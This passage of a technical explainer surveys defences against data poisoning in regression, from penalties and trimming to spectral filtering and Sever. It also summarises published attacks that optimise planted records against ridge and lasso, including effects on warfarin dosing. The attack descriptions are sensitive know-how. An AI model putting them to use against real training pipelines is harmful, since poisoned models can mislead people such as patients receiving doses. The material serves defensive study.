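which is not the ordinary misfit plus a fixed penalty. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, proved that it lies between ‖r‖ + cΣ|βⱼ| and ‖r‖ + √n·cΣ|βⱼ|. It equals the upper value when all the residuals have the same size, and comes close to the lower one when a single residual dwarfs the others. With 10,000 records, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100.

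They also worked out which combinations of loss and permitted shift make a penalty exactly equivalent to worst-case protection. Where the equivalence fails, the two approaches may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty strength λ. An analyst who has measured the errors in the data then can't get the protected fit by tuning λ and has to solve the worst-case problem directly.

### Moving a distribution

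The same idea extends from tables to distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance records must move to turn one into the other. Moving every record by 0.1 in the same direction gives a distance of 0.1, as does moving 1% of them by 10. Distributionally robust optimisation, the subject of the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), chooses the model with the smallest worst-case average loss over a neighbourhood of distributions, such as all those within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data.

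This too leads to a penalty. If moving a record by a distance d changes its loss by at most Sd, where S depends on the coefficients, then the worst-case average loss is at most the ordinary average plus ρS. For absolute errors, S is ‖β‖ if only the features can move.

*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) applied the argument to poisoned training data. A share ε of the records comes from an attacker's distribution and the rest from a clean one. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the two, the mixture lies within εW of the clean distribution. Farokhi sets ρ to εW plus an allowance for sampling error. With high probability, the model's average loss on clean data is then no greater than the minimised penalised loss.

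To use this guarantee, the defender must know how far the planted records can be from the clean data. With 1% contamination, εW is 0.1 if the planted records lie 10 units away and 10 if they lie 1,000 units away. Farokhi's formula for squared error therefore assumes that both features and responses have known limits. The allowance for sampling error is also large for records with many entries. If each record contains twelve numbers, the allowance shrinks as the twelfth root of the number of records, n, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many records.

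Farokhi tested such penalties on red wine ratings, Boston house prices and census records, using half of each dataset for training. The attacks replaced the features of some records with random noise, set wine ratings to the maximum of 10, or flipped the income labels in the census data. At high contamination, the penalised models predicted clean test data better than the unpenalised ones. With no attack, they predicted worse than the unpenalised ones on the wine data. The experiments support the claim that a penalty makes a model less sensitive to crude corruption, but Farokhi did not design any of the attacks to defeat the penalty.

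The method does not help without a limit on how far an adversary can move the data. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) considers an adversary who can replace a share of the distribution with anything. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is then infinite for every model and cannot be used to choose between them.

### A few records with limited values

If a pipeline caps the values it accepts, a ridge penalty does limit what a few records can do, and the proof is short. Let ℓᵢ(β) be the loss on record i, and suppose that the fit minimises

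F(β) = (1/n)Σᵢℓᵢ(β) + (λ/2)‖β‖².

Each loss must be convex, and its gradient must never be longer than L, so moving the coefficients by a distance d changes the loss on any record by at most Ld. The penalty must cover every coefficient, including any intercept. An attacker replaces k records, which turns F into F′ and moves the best fit a distance d, from β to β′.

The penalty makes F curve upwards, so at a distance d from its minimum F is higher by at least (λ/2)d². The same holds for F′ around its own minimum. Adding the two inequalities gives

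λd² ≤ [F(β′) − F(β)] − [F′(β′) − F′(β)].

On the right-hand side the penalties cancel, as do the losses on all the records that the attacker left alone. Each replacement leaves behind two changes in loss, one for the old record and one for the new, and neither exceeds Ld/n. Hence λd² ≤ 2kLd/n, and

d ≤ 2kL/(λn).

With one replaced record and L = 1, this limit is 2/(nλ), which *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) uses to calculate how much random noise will hide one person's data.

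Logistic regression satisfies the conditions with L = 1 if the pipeline scales any feature vector longer than 1 down to length 1. The table shows the limit for 100,000 records and, for comparison, an upper bound on the length of the coefficient vector at each penalty strength.

| λ | Longest possible coefficient vector | Largest shift, 100 bad records | Largest shift, 5,000 bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
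| 0.001 | 37.2 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.02 | 1 |

At λ = 0.01, 100 bad records can move the coefficients by at most 0.2, so the score of any new case with features of length 1 or less also moves by at most 0.2. If that score is above 0.2 or below −0.2, the bad records can't have changed the predicted class, and the pipeline can certify the prediction. With 5,000 bad records, 5% of the data, the limit is 10, which is almost as long as the longest vector the method can return, and few predictions would be certified. A stronger penalty lowers the limit, but it also pulls scores towards zero, and scores too close to zero can't be certified.

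The solution can move by at most 2L/λ times the contamination fraction, and no smaller limit holds in general. If each record's loss is a straight line with slope L or −L, an attacker who reverses k of the slopes moves the solution by exactly 2kL/(λn). *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds a related dependence when n machines train a model together and f of them hold poisoned data. Even with a robust rule for combining their results, the model's sensitivity to one honest record can grow in proportion to f/(n − f).

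Squared error on unlimited values fails the condition on L. At the correct slope of 2, the earlier planted record with x = 1,000 and y = −5,000 has a residual of −7,000 and a gradient of 14 million, and a more extreme record would have a larger gradient. A loss with limited slope also fails if the features are unlimited, because the gradient is that slope multiplied by the features. Capping both the features and the response at length 1 gives the gradient of squared error a finite limit, but at λ = 0.01 it can still reach about 30, so 100 bad records could cause a shift of 6 instead of 0.2.

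The lasso has no comparable guarantee even when all values are limited. Xu and his co-authors proved this in their paper on the lasso, using a table in which every feature appears twice. The lasso can put its weight on either copy for the same penalty. They then add one record whose response is zero, with zeros in the first copy and other values in the second. A fit that uses only the first copy predicts this record perfectly. Without the record, a fit that uses only the second copy is just as good, but its prediction for the record can be as wrong as any that the lasso makes on such data. One record can therefore determine which fit the lasso chooses, however many other records there are. Ridge would divide the weight equally between the copies, and the effect of one record on its predictions shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

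*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) shows that capping the inputs also allows a suitable limit on ‖β‖ to keep the loss on clean training records close to the loss on new cases. An attacker then can't ruin the model's predictions without also making it fit the clean training data badly.

### A penalty on the records themselves

All these penalties fall on the coefficients. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, put the penalty on the records. Their mean-shift model is

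y = Xβ + γ + noise,

where X is the table of features and γ contains a separate shift γᵢ for each record. An honest record has γᵢ = 0, and a record with a bad response has a shift that accounts for the discrepancy. The model has n + p unknowns for only n records, and without a penalty it could fit any data perfectly by setting γ equal to y. A penalty on γ means that the fit uses shifts only where they reduce the misfit enough to pay for themselves.

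The obvious choice is the lasso's penalty, so that the fit minimises

½Σᵢ(rᵢ − γᵢ)² + λΣᵢ|γᵢ|,

where rᵢ is the residual before the shift. For given coefficients, each γᵢ has a simple solution. If |rᵢ| is at most λ, the best shift is zero and the record costs rᵢ²/2. If |rᵢ| is larger, the best shift absorbs all but λ of the residual, and the record costs λ²/2 + λ(|rᵢ| − λ), or λ|rᵢ| − λ²/2. These two expressions together are Huber's loss. The best-known loss function in robust statistics is therefore least squares with a lasso penalty on the records.

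It also has the weakness of Huber's loss at leverage points. An alternative is a penalty of λ²/2 for every non-zero shift, whatever its size. Each record then adds either rᵢ²/2 or λ²/2 to the objective, whichever is smaller, so no record can add more than λ²/2. In the one-feature example with λ = 5, the two penalties give these results.

| Planted record | Slope, lasso penalty | Records shifted | Slope, fixed charge | Records shifted |
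|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1,000 | 2.05 | The planted one | 2.00 | The planted one |
| x = 1,000, y = −5,000 | −5.00 | All 100 clean ones | 2.00 | The planted one |

In the second row, the lasso penalty produces a line through the planted record and treats every honest record as an outlier, because the penalty for shifting 100 honest records by about 2 each is far smaller than the penalty for shifting the planted one by about 7,000. With a fixed penalty for each shifted record, the total is 12.5 for the one large shift and 1,250 for the hundred small ones.

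She and Owen found the same pattern in a standard artificial test set of 75 records, in which the first ten are outliers and the next four are honest records with unusual features. With the lasso penalty, their method flagged the four honest records and missed all ten outliers, and changing λ did not fix this. With a rule equivalent to the fixed charge, it flagged exactly the ten outliers and estimated their shifts at between 9.7 and 10.8, close to the true value of 10.

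In a larger simulation, 200 of 1,000 records were outliers at a leverage point. The tuned method missed 0.4% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest records. The MM-estimator, a standard robust regression method, missed 57% of the outliers. All the outliers had the same features and the same shift, so the result doesn't show how well the tuned method would work against an attacker who had studied it.

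The fixed penalty makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one. She and Owen generally start it from another robust regression, and the result depends on the quality of that first fit. Pensia and colleagues instead keep Huber's loss and screen the features before fitting. They proved that when the clean features are independent standard normal variables, the error due to contamination is of order ε√log(1/ε), however extreme the planted records are.

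Replacing the fixed penalty on shifts with a limit on their number gives trimming. Up to n − h records can be shifted without penalty, and the rest cannot be shifted. The best use of these shifts is to cancel the n − h largest residuals. The result is least trimmed squares, a least-squares fit to the h records with the smallest residuals.

### Worst-case and best-case corrections

Robust optimisation minimises the misfit under the most damaging correction to the data, whereas the mean-shift model minimises it under the most helpful one. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) draws this contrast between the lasso, as a "min-max" problem, and least trimmed squares, as a "min-min" problem.

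*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) attributes the difference to when the data changes. Pessimism suits changes that come after the model is fixed, such as new cases that differ from the training data. Poisoning happens before the fit, and undoing it calls for optimism about what the clean data looked like. Pessimism can even make matters worse because, as *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* observes, the worst-case distribution typically moves outlying records further out and so magnifies their influence.

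Worst-case reasoning can still resist outliers if it includes assumptions about the clean data. The same paper shows that restricting the worst case to plausible clean distributions gives an estimator with the best possible guarantee, at least with unlimited data. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) constructed the smallest set of distributions that contains the true one with a given confidence when some data are corrupt. Under parametric assumptions like Huber's, their set is never larger than the one based on his optimal estimator. They conclude that distributionally robust methods are usually too cautious because they assume too little about the clean data.

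A penalty is therefore a poor guide to which attacks a method can withstand. Alfons and colleagues' sparse least trimmed squares combines a lasso penalty on the coefficients with n − h free shifts for the records. Its breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, or 26% for 100 records and h = 75. The penalty contributes nothing to that figure. With h = 100, there are no free shifts, so the method is the ordinary lasso and its breakdown point is 1%.

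## How do robust estimators limit bad records, and what do they cost?

Sparse least trimmed squares combines a lasso penalty with a proved limit on the damage planted records can do. In exchange, it is less accurate on clean data and much harder to compute. Other robust estimators make different trade-offs, which also change when each record has thousands of features.

### A penalty and a guarantee together

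Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, fits only the h records with the smallest squared residuals. Alfons and colleagues added the lasso penalty. With the squared residuals in increasing order, r²₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r²₍ₙ₎, their fit minimises

r²₍₁₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎ + λΣⱼ|βⱼ|.

They recommend setting h to about three quarters of n.

The proof that its breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n has two halves. Suppose first that the attacker replaces at most n − h records, so that at least h clean ones remain, and let M be the largest absolute response among the clean records. If all coefficients are zero, the h smallest squared residuals sum to at most hM². The best fit cannot have a higher total than this, and its penalty is part of its total, so

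Σⱼ|βⱼ| ≤ hM²/λ.

This limit does not depend on the planted values. If the attacker replaces one more record, every set of h records contains at least one planted record, and the single-record attack on the lasso works again.

The guarantee relies on both the penalty and the trimming. The breakdown point is the same for every positive λ, but the proof requires λ to be positive. Without the penalty, the breakdown point also depends on the number of features, and the method fails altogether if that number exceeds h.

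With 100 records at x = 1 and y = 2, h = 75 and λ = 10, the slope on clean data is 1.93. If up to 25 records are bad, the formula limits the slope to 30, but the attacker can actually only move it between 1.84 and 1.96. This is because any 75 records still include at least 50 clean ones, which agree perfectly. Noisy clean records would leave the attacker more room.

### Finding the records to keep

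There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 75 records out of 100, so software searches instead of trying them all. The search repeats a concentration step, which fits the lasso to the current h records, computes the residuals of all n, and keeps the h with the smallest squared residuals. Neither the refit nor the new selection can raise the total, so the search eventually reaches a set that the step leaves unchanged.

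That set may be a bad one. In the example, suppose the attacker replaces 25 records with copies of x = 1,000 and y = −5,000. A search that starts with a slope of −5 keeps all 25 planted records, because the line passes through them, and 50 clean records, which the line misses by 7 each. The refit gives −5 again, so the search stops with a total squared error of about 2,500, compared with about 20 for the best fit.

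The remedy is to run the search from many starting points. Alfons and colleagues' software draws three records at random, fits a lasso to them and begins with the h records closest to that fit. It does this 500 times, runs two concentration steps from each start, and continues with only the ten best. If a quarter of the records are bad, all three records in a draw are clean about 42% of the time. Ordinary least trimmed squares needs as many records per start as there are features. With 50 features and the same share of bad records, fewer than one draw in a million would be clean, so a user would need about eight million starts for a 99% chance of at least one clean draw.

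A final reweighting step recovers some of the good records that trimming discarded. The software uses the h records it kept to estimate the spread of residuals among good records. It then drops records whose residuals exceed 2.24 times that spread, a cutoff that would flag about 2.5% of clean, normally distributed data, and fits the lasso to the rest.

Alfons and colleagues' simulations with 10% bad records also covered sparse trimming and a case with 20,000 features. The prediction errors were as follows.

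| Data | Method | No contamination | Bad responses and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 records, 50 features | Lasso | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| | Sparse trimming, before reweighting | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| | Sparse trimming, reweighted | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 100 records, 1,000 features | Lasso | 0.62 | 2.53 |
| | Sparse trimming, before reweighting | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| | Sparse trimming, reweighted | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 100 records, 20,000 features | Lasso | 1.43 | 5.57 |
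| | Sparse trimming, before reweighting | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| | Sparse trimming, reweighted | 2.88 | 2.57 |

With 20,000 features, the trimmed fit has twice the lasso's error on clean data. It consistently does slightly worse on clean data than on contaminated data, because it always discards a quarter of the records, even when all of them are good. In a harder test with tightly clustered outliers, its error rose for outliers of intermediate size and fell again for larger ones, so an attacker does better with records just plausible enough to survive the trimming than with extreme ones.

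The same paper applied the method to 59 cancer cell lines from the US National Cancer Institute, using 22,283 gene-expression measurements per cell line to predict the level of a protein, keratin 18. The lasso selected 52 genes and sparse trimming selected 33, with only three in common. One of the three was the gene for keratin 8, which typically forms filaments with keratin 18. Sparse trimming flagged 13 of the 59 cell lines as outliers and had a prediction error of 0.721, against 1.058 for the lasso.

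That error score leaves out the 14 worst predictions for each method, so it measures how well a model fits the majority of the cell lines. Nobody planted these outliers, and the 13 lines may be biologically different rather than badly measured. An unattended pipeline running this analysis would produce a model that fits the majority better but doesn't describe the remaining lines.

### MM-estimators and distilled models

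Trimming gives each record a weight of one or zero. An MM-estimator lowers the weight gradually. It starts from a fit with a high breakdown point, often least trimmed squares, and measures the spread s of the residuals around that fit. Holding s fixed, it then minimises the sum of a bounded loss. With one common choice, a record whose residual is t times s gets the weight

(1 − (t/4.685)²)² if |t| < 4.685, and zero otherwise.

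A record exactly on the line gets full weight, one at t = 2 gets 0.67 and one at t = 3 gets 0.35.

*Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (Shin and Park, 2026) uses an MM-estimator that has a nominal breakdown point of 50% and is 95% as efficient as least squares on clean normal data. This combination has made the method a standard choice, but moderate outliers can still distort the fit. A record's influence on the fit is its weight times its residual. This product is largest at a scaled residual of about t = 2.1, where legitimate records are also common.

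There are two ways to make such a fit sparse. The MM-lasso and a related method, PENSE, add a penalty to the robust objective. This objective has many local minima, and the software has to search again for each value of λ. Shin and Park compute the robust fit once and then fit a sparse model to its predictions instead of the original responses, which they call penalised distillation. Bad responses can affect the sparse model's coefficients only through the robust fit and one estimate of spread used for tuning. If the robust fit stays bounded when an attacker replaces some responses, so does every sparse model on the regularisation path.

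The proof assumes fixed, clean features, so it does not cover leverage points. Shin and Park also found that the robust fit fails without warning when there are too many features for the number of records, unless a screening step first removes most of the features. On superconductor data, the distilled model's predictions stayed stable when they shifted some training responses, but the model kept about 67 to 69 of the 81 coefficients. A stronger penalty cut this to about 13 but made the predictions visibly worse.

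### Medians of averages

Median-of-means is an older way to get a robust average. It divides the records at random into K blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the K averages. Each planted record can corrupt only one block, so k planted records cannot push the result arbitrarily far if K is greater than 2k.

Smaller blocks limit the attacker more, but they leave the estimate further from the mean when the data are skewed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are bad and the rest are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With 400 blocks of 25 records, the attacker can spoil up to a quarter of the blocks and shift the median of the block averages by about 0.09. With 2,000 blocks of five, the attacker can spoil at most 5% of the blocks and shift the median by about 0.03. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is skewed, the ordinary median is 0.69, and the median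 of block averages is 0.93 with blocks of five and 0.99 with blocks of 25.

Lecué and Lerasle turned this into a method for training models. At each step, the algorithm draws new random blocks, computes the average loss in each and updates the model on the block with the median loss. A step can take less computation than an ordinary one because it uses only one block. The algorithm can also count how often each record lands in the chosen block, and records with low counts are likely outliers. For a model with d coefficients and noise variance σ², their estimators tolerate on the order of σ²d outliers without the error shrinking more slowly. With more outliers, the error grows in proportion to their share of the data.

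### When every record has many features

An attacker who controls 10% of the records can shift the median of a single number by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose each record has d features, all independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the analyst takes the median of each feature separately. An attacker who places the planted records far out in every feature shifts every median by 0.14, so the whole estimate is off by 0.14√d, or 14 standard deviations at d = 10,000. Each median is still within its limit, but a model that scores records along the direction of the attack would be wrong about nearly all of them.

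An attacker can also move the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, by an amount of order ε√d (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). The Tukey median, a point chosen to be central in every direction at once, keeps the error to order ε whatever the dimension, but computing it is intractable in general. One exact alternative checks about 2ᵈ directions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 features.

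Deleting distant records first does not solve the problem. A clean record with 10,000 such features typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, because many small deviations add up. An attacker can plant records in which every feature equals 1, which also lie at distance 100 although each value is only one standard deviation above average. No check on single features or on total distance would flag these records, yet if they make up 10% of the data, they move the mean a distance of 10.

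### The spectral filter

These records can be detected because they all lie in the same direction. To move the mean by an amount s, a share ε of planted records must lie s/ε from the centre on average, which adds roughly s²/ε to the variance along that direction. The table shows the effect of placing 10% of the records at a given distance from the centre in one direction, where the clean data has a variance of 1.

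| Distance of planted records | Shift of the mean | Variance in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 901 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

At a distance of 1 the records leave no trace in the variance, but they also move the mean by only 0.1. The spectral filter, which Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and four co-authors developed in 2016, uses this link between harm and visibility:

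1. Compute the mean of the records and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove or downweight records with high scores, and go back to the first step.

The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane describes several rules for removing records. One simple rule draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every record that scores above it. With planted records at distance 100, the mean is at 10, so planted records score about 90² = 8,100 and clean ones about 10² = 100. The threshold falls above 250 about 97% of the time, and the filter then removes all the planted records and hardly any clean ones.

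Against a subtler attack, the filter also removes some honest records. The proof requires only that it remove at least as many planted records as honest ones on average. There are only εn planted records, so the filter removes at most εn honest ones on average. Some planted records may remain at the end, but they then add too little variance to move the mean far.

The error bound depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean records. The table gives the value of each formula at d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. These values leave out constant factors that the theorems do not specify, so they show only rough scale.

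| Clean records | Records needed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than normal | d/ε², or 1,000,000 | ε√log(1/ε), or 0.15 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | d/ε, or 100,000 | σ√ε, or 0.32σ |

Neither error grows with the number of features, but the number of records needed does, because the filter has to distinguish an attack from chance variation. With only 10,000 clean records of 10,000 features each, the variance in the most extreme direction would be about 4 by chance alone. Planted records almost six standard deviations out could then go undetected and move the mean by about 0.6.

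Both bounds also assume that the analyst knows how much clean data can vary. If clean data vary a great deal in some direction for a legitimate reason, such as a minority group that differs from the rest, the filter may delete that group's records. Huber's textbook, as quoted by Pensia and colleagues, says the statistician's task with sizable minority components is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them", but an unattended pipeline has no statistician to do this.

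The original algorithm needed too much data and time for large problems. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced both and ran the filter in hundreds of dimensions. One test used European genetic data, whose main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. The filter recovered the map after noise was added to the data.

### From averages to trained models

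Training a model also involves an average. Each record's loss has a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of that record's pull on the coefficients, and ordinary training stops when the average gradient is zero. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the spectral filter to these gradients. Its algorithm, also called Sever, trains the model as usual, then computes each record's gradient at the trained coefficients and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes records with extreme gradients in that direction, retrains, and repeats until it finds no more records to remove.

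Suppose 1% of the records are planted and have pulled the model away from the fit that the honest records alone would give. The honest gradients then have a non-zero average, which the planted gradients must cancel. Because there are 99 honest records for each planted one, the average planted gradient must be 99 times as large as the average honest gradient and point the opposite way.

If the gradients of the clean records have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds a point where the average gradient on clean data has size at most of order σ√ε, with probability at least 0.9. This bound does not depend on the number of coefficients. For convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, it also implies that the loss is close to the lowest possible. For neural networks, it guarantees only a point where training would stop, and the model at that point may be poor.

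The theorems can require far more data than is practical to collect. The version for linear regression requires on the order of d⁵/ε² records, which is about 10¹² for d = 100 features and ε = 10% contamination.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever with regularised models. They had chosen the penalty strength on clean data, which favours regularisation. One test used 3,084 chemical compounds with 410 features. In the planted records, the correlation between features and response was the reverse of that in the clean data, so ridge regression returned coefficients near zero. The mean squared error without an attack was 1.23. With 10% planted records, Sever's error was 1.42. Other defences, such as removing the records with the largest losses, had errors between 1.51 and 2.33, and most did worse than no defence because they removed mainly honest records.

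In a spam-filtering test with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features, planting 1% bad records raised the error rate from 3% to at most 7.3% with Sever. With the other defences, the maximum ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. When 3% of the records were planted, Sever's error reached 13.5%. The model at first classified some planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less.

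The theorem does not cover these experiments. It would require on the order of d/ε records, or about 500,000 emails at 1% contamination. The experiments also replace the random threshold with a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of records in each round, based on the true contamination fraction, which the operators of a real pipeline would have to guess.

### Accuracy on clean data

Efficiency measures how precise a robust estimator is on clean data, compared with the ordinary mean or least-squares fit. It is the ordinary estimator's variance divided by the robust estimator's variance. An efficiency of 50% means the robust estimator needs twice as many records for the same precision. The table gives efficiencies for large samples of normal data.

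| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Records needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or least squares | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 1,570 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 0.9n | 10% | 56% | 1,780 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 0.75n | 25% | 28% | 3,620 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 0.5n | 50% | 7% | 14,000 |
| MM-estimator | 50% | 95% | 1,050 |

When least trimmed squares discards a quarter of the good records, it loses almost three quarters of its efficiency, whereas discarding a quarter at random would lose only a quarter. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) attributes the loss to the removal of good records, but the extra loss arises because the choice of records to discard depends on the fitted line. If the line moves slightly, some records on one side drop out and others on the other side replace them, so the sum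 of the retained squared residuals hardly changes and the data determine the line's position only weakly.

On clean data that meet its assumptions, the spectral filter normally finds no excess variance and returns the ordinary mean, so it loses almost no accuracy. However, it needs many records and knowledge of their spread.

In 2025, Zuo derived error bounds for penalised trimming that hold for a finite number of records. The bounds assume normal errors in every record, so they describe the error that trimming adds on clean data rather than the effect of an attack. Without a ridge term, the bound on prediction error is similar to the lasso's, with an added term that Zuo calls the "price of robustness". The bound matches the lasso's rate only if the logarithm of the number of possible subsets of h records grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features. With 100 records, h =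 75 and 1,000 features, these logarithms are about 54 and 7. If h stays at three quarters of n, the first logarithm grows in proportion to n, and the bound does not shrink to zero as data accumulate.

### Computing time and the exact optimum

Sparse trimming uses 500 starts, which require more than 1,000 lasso fits for each λ and more than 40,000 for a search over 40 values of λ. Alfons and colleagues found this reasonably fast up to about 10,000 features and slow beyond that, although the starts can run in parallel. Sever adds one calculation of a main direction and one retraining for each round of removal. For a large model, retraining accounts for most of the added computation.

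Even 500 starts do not guarantee the best fit, which is what the theorems about least trimmed squares describe. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) point out in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* that the usual software can stop far from the optimum, and that its answer need not have any of the properties proved for the estimator. They study a version with a ridge penalty and a fixed penalty for each omitted record, and solve it by branch and bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that provably contains no solution better than the best found so far.

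Earlier exact methods of this kind could handle about 100 records and ten features. On simulated data with 5,000 records and 20 features, the new solver took one minute to find a fit within a proven 1% of the best possible total, which no competing method managed in an hour. In the worst case, the solver must still examine on the order of nᵖ⁺¹ groups for n records and p features, or about 10⁷⁸ here, so a pipeline needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when the solver reaches it.

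Part of the guarantee holds even if the software doesn't find the best fit. The proof that sparse trimming has bounded coefficients requires only that the fit's total be no higher than the total with all coefficients at zero. Software can check this for any fit it finds. In the earlier example, the all-zero fit has a total of 75 × 2² = 300, so the slope of −5, with a total of 2,500, fails the check. A fit that passes cannot be arbitrarily bad, though it may still be far from the best one.

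### Which hardness results still stand

Computing least trimmed squares or the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. If P ≠ NP, which remains unproved, no algorithm can compute either one exactly in polynomial time.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two other assumptions about running times. One of its algorithms decides in time of order n¹·⁹⁹⁹² whether three of n numbers sum to zero, and another finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network in time of order n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵. Many lower limits on running time in computational geometry, the field behind some exact trimming algorithms, had depended on the assumption that the first problem takes time of order n².

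Neither result gives a fast algorithm for trimming or for the Tukey median, and the NP-hardness proofs do not depend on either assumption. When the number of features p is fixed, exact trimming is not hard in this sense, because its worst-case running time, of order nᵖ⁺¹, is polynomial in n.

The limits on filtering are theorems about statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, no such algorithm can improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for normal data in polynomial time if the attacker can replace records. Pensia and colleagues cite a similar limit for regression when the analyst does not know how the features vary together. With p features, an efficient algorithm of this type then needs about p² records to push the error below order √ε, or 100 million records for 10,000 features. These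 theorems do not depend on assumptions about P and NP or on the two refuted hypotheses, but an algorithm outside the class might do better.

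## How do the two approaches perform when a model is attacked?

The theory so far suggests that an attacker who chooses planted records well can defeat a penalty, and that trimming limits the damage up to a point. Experiments broadly support this. They also show that a penalty can help a good deal when the pipeline caps its inputs and the defender has some clean data, and that attackers can get past trimming by planting many ordinary-looking records.

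### Warfarin doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues ran the standard test of regularised regression under attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They attacked least squares, ridge, the lasso and the elastic net, which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties. They used three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 5,700 patients, interest rates on 887,383 loans, and sale prices of 1,460 houses. They took 1,400 records from each, scaled all the values to between 0 and 1, and kept the planted records within the same range. The poisoning rate ranged from 4% to 20%.

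The victim fits a model by minimising the penalised loss, and the attacker looks for the planted records that make the fitted model predict worst. Jagielski and colleagues start with records whose responses they have flipped. They calculate how a small change in each planted value would alter the fitted model's error, move the values in the most harmful direction, and repeat until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks on classifiers adjusted only the features in this way. Adjusting the responses as well made the attack much more damaging. For the lasso on house prices at 20% poison, the mean squared error was 0.054 under the older attack and 0.369 under the best new one. Across all the experiments, the worst attack raised the error to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

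For warfarin, they translated the errors into doses. The table shows how much the predicted dose changed at 20% poison.

| Share of patients | Change in dose with ridge, at least | Change in dose with the lasso, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median dose in the clean data was 30 mg a week, so a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients still had their doses changed by at least 75%.

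An attacker doesn't need much information to do this. Jagielski and colleagues tested a quick attack that uses only the mean and covariance of the data and some queries to the model. It draws records from a normal distribution, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and gives each record whichever extreme response is further from the model's prediction. On the house data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full optimisation. It was usually only slightly less effective, and against the lasso on the loan data it did 11% more damage than the full optimisation. The full attack also worked in most cases when the attacker optimised the planted records on a separate sample of similar data.

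### Trimming against the same attacks

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, a penalised form of least trimmed squares. The user supplies the number of planted records, and TRIM drops that many, choosing which records to drop with the same concentration steps as sparse trimming. With TRIM, the median increase in error across all attacks and datasets was 6.1%, and one attack in five raised the error by more than 27.2%.

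Older robust methods did much worse than TRIM. Regression with the Huber loss often had a larger error than regression with no defence. On one dataset, its error was 131.8 times TRIM's, and RANSAC's was 17.5 times TRIM's. RANSAC fits models to many small random samples and looks for one that fits most records. Both methods look for outliers, but planted records confined to the range of the clean data need not be outliers.

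Some accounts of TRIM still give better figures than these. Jagielski and colleagues originally reported that its error was within 1% of the clean model's in every case, but a bug in their code had made the results look too good. The figures above come from the corrected version.

TRIM has a theorem behind it that makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the planted records. In this theorem n counts only the clean records, and the attacker adds αn more. Let θ* be the model fitted to the clean data and θ̂ the best possible trimmed fit to the poisoned data. Then some set of (1 − α)n clean records satisfies

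error of θ̂ on that set ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × penalised loss of θ* on the clean data.

The proof compares the n records kept by the best trimmed fit with the n clean records. The clean records are also a possible choice, so the best trimmed fit has a penalised loss no higher than that of θ*. At most αn of the records it keeps are planted, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared errors on these clean records sum to no more than the total for all n kept records. Dividing that total by (1 − α)n instead of n makes the average larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α), the factor in the theorem.

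At α = 20%, the factor is 1.25. Since α is the ratio of planted records to clean ones, planted records make up 16.7% of the whole dataset in this case. If they make up 20% of the whole dataset, α is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

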